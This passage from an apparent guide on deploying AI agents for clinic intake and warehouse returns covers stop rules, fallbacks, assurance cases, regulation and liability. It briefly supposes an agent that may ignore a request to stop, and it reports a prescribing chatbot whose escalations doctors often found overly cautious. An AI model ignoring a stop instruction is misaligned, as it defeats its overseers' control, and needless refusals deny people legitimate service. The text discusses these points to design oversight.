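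Utah's results show how a reasonable improvement can weaken earlier evidence. Doctors considered 31% of the chatbot's escalations overly cautious, or nearly 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Patients would benefit from faster renewals, but the 91% agreement was measured on the cautious version, and the additional approvals would come from cases that version escalated as too doubtful. Those cases need a separate test. The company also hopes to add new drugs, which would have to be handled like a new product in the warehouse.

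Vendors may not announce every change. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello's warning that a vendor may change a tool significantly after a customer has accepted it, with less scrutiny than before. A buyer's contract can require a fixed model version and advance notice of updates. The harness can also run 50 old cases in a test system every night and alert someone if the results shift. After an approved change, the new release can start with 5% of eligible cases while the old one handles the rest, so a fault reaches fewer people and both releases run under the same day's conditions.

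### When to stop the agent

The organisation should agree on stop rules before the agent starts, while nobody has a stake in defending the launch. Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed* that the hospital system Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy levelled off near 80%. A rule such as "end the trial if accuracy is below 95% after two rounds of corrections" makes that decision easier, because staff don't have to argue over whether a third round might help.

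For our two procedures, the rules might be as follows.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A recalled drill reaches the shelf, or one patient's details enter another's record | Stop that type of action at every site and investigate |
| An audit shows that a severity class has exceeded its limit | Return those cases to staff approval |
| The morning recall test fails, or the harness stops writing its log | Block restocking or registration until someone fixes it |
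| Escalations leave their normal range for two days | Keep the agent at its current stage and look for the cause |

Any employee at the returns bench or intake desk should be able to stop the agent, but only a named manager should be able to restart it. An unnecessary stop loses a few hours of work, but if the employee has to find a manager first, another dozen faulty cases may go through. The stop switch should halt the harness or disable the agent's account, because the agent may not follow a message asking it to stop. After a stop, someone must also check for payments and updates that were already under way.

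Stopping the agent is useful only if people can take over its work. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to register a patient by hand. The group's 2,000 daily intakes would take 333 hours. Its three reviewers have 30 hours between them, enough to register 180 patients, or 9% of the total. If the clinics have reassigned everyone else, their managers will be under pressure to keep a faulty agent running. A realistic fallback might put urgent patients first, postpone details that a routine visit doesn't need, and call in trained staff from other departments. The clinics should practise this fallback on an ordinary morning.

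Practice also helps clerks keep their skills. A clerk who only approves suggestions for a year may forget how to search for a duplicate record, and someone hired in that year may never have learned. The clinics could have clerks register a random 5% of eligible patients without the agent. Registering up to 100 patients a day this way would take nearly 17 staff-hours, a substantial part of the time the agent saves, but clerks would stay able to do the work and the clinics could continuously compare the agent with staff. After 20 days, the clinics would have up to 2,000 manual registrations, enough to compare common errors such as misspellings, but not wrong matches.

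### Correcting cases already processed

Stopping the agent doesn't correct the cases it has already finished. Suppose a renamed column disables the recall check, and nobody notices for four days because the morning test isn't running. At 150 returns a day, the agent may have processed 600 items without a working check. If 50 in 10,000 returns are recalled or hazardous, the 600 include about three such items that nobody has identified.

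The warehouse should first stop selling everything the agent restocked in those four days. Code can compare all 600 serial numbers with a correct recall list within minutes. Employees can then remove the matching drills still on the shelf and use the order system to identify the buyers of any already sold. Those buyers need a phone call as well as an email, since an emailed battery warning can easily end up in a spam folder. The warehouse should also promptly ask a lawyer whether it has to notify the regulator.

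Errors in patient records can be harder to trace because other systems copy them. A wrong membership number may reach billing and the pharmacy before the intake desk corrects it. If the agent added an allergy to the wrong patient's record, staff have to correct both records, and a clinician has to check whether anyone prescribed a drug based on the error.

Staff should have the agent correct about 20 of the affected cases first, and compare each one with the original evidence before the agent corrects the rest. A faulty correction could damage records that were right.

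## Making the case for approval

Someone has to approve each step from shadow running to independent work. By then the organisation has test results, audit figures, harness rules and a list of possible errors. A manager could read all of it and still not know whether it justifies letting the agent register patients. An assurance case sets out that justification as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries have written such documents for decades, usually calling them "safety cases".

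### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "release 12 of the intake agent is acceptably safe for adult non-urgent registration at this clinic." "Acceptably safe" needs a definition that someone can check. It might mean that every severity class stays within the limit the clinic set before testing, that the agent mixes up patients no more often than clerks do, and that a named person has accepted the remaining risk.

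The claim applies only under the conditions of use. At this clinic, the patient must be at least 18 and have a routine appointment, a reviewer must be on duty, and the review queue must be below its limit. If any of these conditions is not met, the harness hands the patient to the front desk.

Sub-claims divide the top claim into statements narrow enough to test. The argument is the set of reasons why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together are enough to establish the top claim. It also helps to write down in advance what would prove each sub-claim wrong (specialists call this a defeater). A compact case for patient intake might look like this (the results are illustrative).

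| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent registers only adults with routine visits | The harness checks age and appointment type, and every test message such as "my chest feels tight" reached a nurse | An urgent patient finishes registration and no nurse hears about it |
| It updates the right patient's record | No wrong match in 600 test cases with similar names, and a person reviews every patient who shares a name | Audits find wrong matches among patients whom nobody reviews |
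| Every allergy a patient mentions reaches a clinician | At most one omission in 600 new test cases | Two omissions, or a common way of describing an allergy that the harness misses |
| A wrong reply from the insurer doesn't count as cover | The harness stopped every planted fault | An out-of-date "valid" gets through |
| Reviewers catch the errors that reach them | They caught 90% of planted errors at their normal speed | The catch rate falls, or reviews get much shorter as the queue grows |
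| The clinic can stop the agent and repair its errors | Staff practised the manual fallback and traced a test error through the log | The desk can't cope during a practice, or nobody can explain a change to a record |
| The evidence describes the agent now in use | The model, prompt, tools, rules and procedure match the tested release | The vendor has changed the model since the test |

Wrong matches show why the case for approval needs an argument as well as evidence. Suppose the clinic registers 400 patients a month who share a name with someone else. The test puts the agent's error rate on such patients at no more than 0.5%, so it makes at most about two wrong matches a month. If reviewers catch 90% of them, at most about one gets through every five months. That estimate holds only if reviewers catch the agent's real mistakes as often as planted ones. If the agent mostly confuses records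 that people also find hard to tell apart, reviewers might catch only half, and up to about one wrong match a month would get through. Neither the test nor the planted errors would reveal this. The clinic could plant harder errors, modelled on mistakes the agent has made.

Whoever makes the case must also show that the sub-claims cover every serious error, which is often the weakest step in the argument. The hospital teams that left missed antibiotic doses out of their failure analysis could have written a convincing case about every failure they listed and still overlooked this one.

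### How the case changes for returns

The warehouse's top claim can be the earlier one about opened power tools, with the same conditions on price, return period, battery and recall list.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No recalled tool leaves the building for reuse | Code checks every serial number, and the harness blocks a known recalled number each morning | A recalled drill turns up in a pallet of salvage |
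| The serial number belongs to the tool in the box | Photographs of the serial plate and the parcel's weight match the order | Staff find drills in boxes from other drills |
| A person has examined every battery | A named employee records each result and finds planted damaged packs | Employees record results faster than anyone could open the case |
| Damaged batteries leave only as dangerous goods | A trained employee packs them, and the agent can't print an ordinary label for them | An ordinary parcel contains a swollen battery |
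| The warehouse can find what it sold by mistake | In a practice recall, staff identified every buyer | Some open-box sales have no serial number on file |

Most of this evidence concerns code, the recall list and the employee at the bench, so more of the warehouse's case than the clinic's would still hold if the language model were replaced. A patient can correct a mistake during registration, but the drill's next buyer never deals with the returns agent and can't notice if it skipped a check. Small refund errors can stay in the cost calculation because they don't affect whether the drill is safe.

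### Who approves an intake agent in England

England has separate standards for the vendor and the hospital, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, which must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use the product. A hospital therefore can't rely only on the vendor's safety case. The vendor couldn't write the hospital's safety case either, because it doesn't know local details such as the intake desk having one reviewer on Fridays.

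The safety case is part of the approval. *Clinical Safety* describes one of NHS England's assurance processes for suppliers, in which a central group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" only after reviewing a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. A hospital's own clinical safety officer would look for similar documents before the agent goes live.

The standards' legal force is changing. The current versions date from 2018, and health bodies must "have regard to" them, which leaves some room to depart from them for good reason. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. But NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* already tells developers that compliance is "legally required". A vendor would be unwise to rely on the weaker duty, since NHS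 buyers can ask for the documents either way. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Participants in earlier focus groups had named AI governance as a critical gap.

### Administrative software and medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software for a health facility's administrative support, such as admissions, appointment schedules and eligibility for health benefits. An agent that only registers patients and checks insurance should fall within that exclusion, so the clinic decides for itself whether to use it.

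Software that makes clinical recommendations needs a closer look. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, sets out four conditions that such software must meet to avoid being a device:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
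3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The lifestyle-risk score in the intake procedure could meet these conditions if a clinician receives it with the answers and points used to calculate it. It doesn't meet them if the agent gives it to the patient with treatment advice, because software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers fits the definition of a device. The FDA doesn't enforce its requirements against every low-risk device, but a clinic would need to check whether that policy covers its software.

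Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, but that the agency's view of the full range of such tools is unclear.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) offer voluntary guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, that covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones. It recommends that hospitals put someone with suitable technical expertise in charge of AI, keep the governing board informed and ask vendors how they tested each tool. It advises frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and allows periodic ones for administrative tools. Clinicians later use the allergy list started at intake, so a clinic that classed intake as purely administrative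 might check it too rarely.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a certificate based on this guidance (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it recognizes hospitals and health systems that have suitable governance, safeguards and monitoring. The certificate doesn't cover products, so a hospital that holds it still has to make a case for each agent.

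### Triage and registration under the EU AI Act

The Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest, but a hospital that buys an agent now will probably still be using it then. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. They do not classify software that schedules medical appointments as high-risk, at least under the part of the Act that deals with emergencies.

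Ordinary registration is closer to scheduling, but who runs the hospital can matter. The Act also lists systems that evaluate, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential services such as healthcare. This category probably includes an agent that assesses whether a patient qualifies for publicly funded treatment, even if an employee makes the final decision, but probably not one that checks private insurance for a private clinic.

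For these high-risk uses, the provider usually carries out its own conformity assessment before launch, without an inspection by a regulator. Many medical devices, however, need an outside body to examine them.

### Adding advice on urgency

Suppose a patient tells the intake agent, "My chest feels tight." In the approved release, the harness stops the registration and calls a nurse. The vendor then offers an update that has the agent ask follow-up questions and tell the patient whether the symptom can wait until Thursday. On screen, the update looks like a small extension of the same conversation.

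| | Registers routine patients | Also advises on urgency |
|---|---|---|
| England | DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply | They still apply, with new hazards to analyse, and the software may also be a medical device |
| US FDA | Administrative support | Advice to patients meets the definition of a device |
| Joint Commission guidance | Periodic checks may be enough | More frequent checks |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk at a private clinic | High-risk if it prioritises emergency patients, and possibly a medical device |

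Sending the advice to a nurse instead of the patient may not avoid the stricter class. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails its fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. In its examples, the FDA is lenient with software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but it treats the same software as a device if the back pain follows an accident. Under the European draft, software that alerts a human call-taker to life-threatening emergency calls is high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do.

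Moving the advice into a separate agent may not avoid high-risk classification either. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the draft guidelines also cover connected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

Even the existing rule is worth a legal check, because the FDA counts software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition and raises an alarm. A rule that calls a nurse whenever anyone mentions chest pain, without judging the cause, is easier to defend as an ordinary front-desk precaution. A clinic shouldn't remove the rule to avoid device regulation.

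The update would also invalidate the assurance case, because its top claim covers only non-urgent registration. Thousands of correct insurance checks are not evidence that the agent can recognise a heart attack.

### Rules for the warehouse

No authority in Britain, the United States or the EU appears to approve a returns agent before use. The law regulates what happens to the goods. Under Britain's General Product Safety Regulations 2005, a distributor must not supply a product it knows to be dangerous, or should have presumed to be dangerous from the information it has. A recall notice the agent never read could still count against the company.

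American retailers must also report certain serious product hazards to the CPSC, generally within 24 hours of learning of them. If ten customers write "battery got hot and smoked" on their return forms and the agent grades the drills without telling anyone, the company will find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the hazard. The harness should alert a person to any mention of smoke, burning or injury.

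Dangerous-goods law applies once a battery leaves the building. Under 49 CFR 173.185, US shippers may not send damaged or defective lithium batteries by air if they could overheat, and must use special packaging on other routes. People who prepare these shipments must be trained, then retrained at least every three years. Britain applies ADR, the European road-transport agreement, which has its own packing rules for damaged lithium batteries. If the agent prints an ordinary label for a swollen battery, the company has broken these rules, even if the agent did well in its tests.

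The EU AI Act is unlikely to add a requirement for prior approval. It covers AI that acts as a safety component of certain regulated products. The July amendment, reported in the Official Journal of the European Union, limits that term to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so systems that only make a service more efficient don't count. Our recall block has a safety purpose, but it isn't a component of the drill.

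### Who answers for an error

Suppose the intake agent omits a penicillin allergy, a clinician approves the registration and the patient has a severe reaction. The clinic, the vendor, the model's developer and the clinician could each blame the others. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* describes how liability is divided among hospital, vendor and clinician as unresolved.

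The organisation that runs the agent is most likely to face the first claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The sum was small, and the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Still, a retailer whose agent promises a customer £88 has little reason to expect that defence to work.

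Vendors will face greater liability in the EU, where a new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) calls it the primary route to compensation for consumers harmed by AI, now that the Commission has shelved a separate directive on AI liability. The new rules apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026, but a substantial modification or update can bring in older ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A vendor that replaces the model in an agent it sold before that date may therefore bring the agent under the new rules.

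Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) adds that the directive eases the burden of proof and extends to fulfilment companies, which store and send out goods for others. Such a company can be liable for a defective drill if the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there. The directive covers injury and damage to consumers' property or data, so it wouldn't compensate a retailer whose agent paid a refund twice.

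The developer of the underlying model may also be liable if the model counts as a defective component. This could be hard to prove when the vendor wrote the prompt and the clinic chose the harness rules.

The law firm Reed Smith points out that vendors can't use a contract to escape liability to injured people under the directive. But the vendor and the hospital can agree who reimburses whom, and a limit in that agreement may matter more than a general promise of safety. For example, if the contract caps the vendor's payments at one year's fees of $60,000 and a claim costs the hospital $1 million, the hospital or its insurer pays the other $940,000. The contract should also settle who monitors the agent, as Joint Commission and CHAI recommend, and who pays to correct affected records.

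The approving clinician's responsibility should depend on what they could see and do. A clinician who ignored the patient's own words on screen is more at fault than one who had 30 seconds to approve a summary that left out the allergy. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A clinic creates one if it adds an approval button mainly to put someone else's name on the decision.

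### The dispute over assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

The critics' best-known example is a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's recent safety case had become a paperwork exercise and missed the danger, and that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping such documents but making them shorter and calling them "risk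 cases".

In health IT, requiring a safety case doesn't ensure that anyone writes a good one, or writes one at all. Safehand, a firm that teaches more than 25 courses a year on the English standards, reports in *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 Standards Part 6* that people interpret basic terms in the hazard log differently, including "initial clinical risk". If one hospital scores a risk before counting its existing safeguards and another scores it afterwards, the same score means different things. In January 2025, clinical safety officers warned that hospitals' past failure to follow the standards could endanger patients, according to an article reposted by Mediformatica.

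Defenders of safety cases often cite Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform where 167 people died in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators present a safety case for each installation, because they had followed detailed rules without examining how their own hazards could combine. Britain has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. But it also got better equipment and a new regulator in the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to safety cases alone.

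*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) provides more direct evidence. William Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety cases and found many errors of reasoning. Critics can fairly point out that these errors remained after earlier reviews, but defenders can reply that outsiders could find them because someone had written the reasoning down.

All 11 of NHS England's focus groups wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory and concluded that no existing standard could replace DCB0129 and DCB0160. The participants included clinical safety officers, whose jobs depend partly on the standards. NHS England also credits the standards with identifying and reducing risks but gives no figures. Few controlled studies compare assurance cases with checklists, so neither side can show how many accidents assurance cases prevent or cause.

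The intake agent shows the kind of gap defenders have in mind. A checklist might cover whether the agent flags conflicting allergies and whether a clinician reviews every flag, and the clinic could truthfully tick both boxes. Someone who had to explain why this protects a patient would notice that it does nothing when the agent misses the allergy, because no clinician sees the case.

Checklists are still better for routine facts, such as whether today's recall list has loaded. To reduce confirmation bias, the clinic can ask someone who gains nothing from the launch to try to refute the case for approval, and keep a record of the objections and replies. That person has a better chance of refuting a case of four or five pages than one of 400.

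### The cost of waiting

People who want to launch sooner can argue that delay also causes harm, because clerks keep making mistakes that the agent would have avoided. Drug regulation offers evidence for both sides. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that stricter US approval rules introduced in 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall. But shortly before those rules, an FDA reviewer refused to approve thalidomide, sparing most American families a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

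A team can estimate the harm from delaying an intake agent. Suppose clerks match 0.2% of the clinics' 2,000 daily registrations to the wrong patient, and the agent with its safeguards would do so in 0.05% (illustrative figures). Each day of delay then means three extra wrong matches. If the new allergy test takes ten working days, waiting for it would lead to 30.

Launching without the test would also do harm. If 100 patients a day mention an allergy in passing and the agent misses 0.33% of those allergies, as in the failed test, it would omit about three allergies over ten days. At the upper confidence limit of 1.05%, it would omit about ten. By these figures, waiting does more harm than launching if both kinds of error are equally dangerous, even without counting the allergies that clerks miss.

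That conclusion depends on the clerks' error rate, which many organisations have never measured, and on the agent performing as well in use as in its tests. A vendor that warns about the harm from delay should be able to supply both sets of figures. The comparison also omits other measures that might reduce the clerks' mistakes in the meantime, such as adding photographs to patients' records.

For returns, delay mostly costs money and customers' patience, which the earlier cost formula already covers.

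The clinics can also launch part of the procedure now by narrowing the top claim to what the evidence already supports. During the new ten-day test, a clerk could ask every patient about allergies and enter the answers while the agent matches records and checks insurance.
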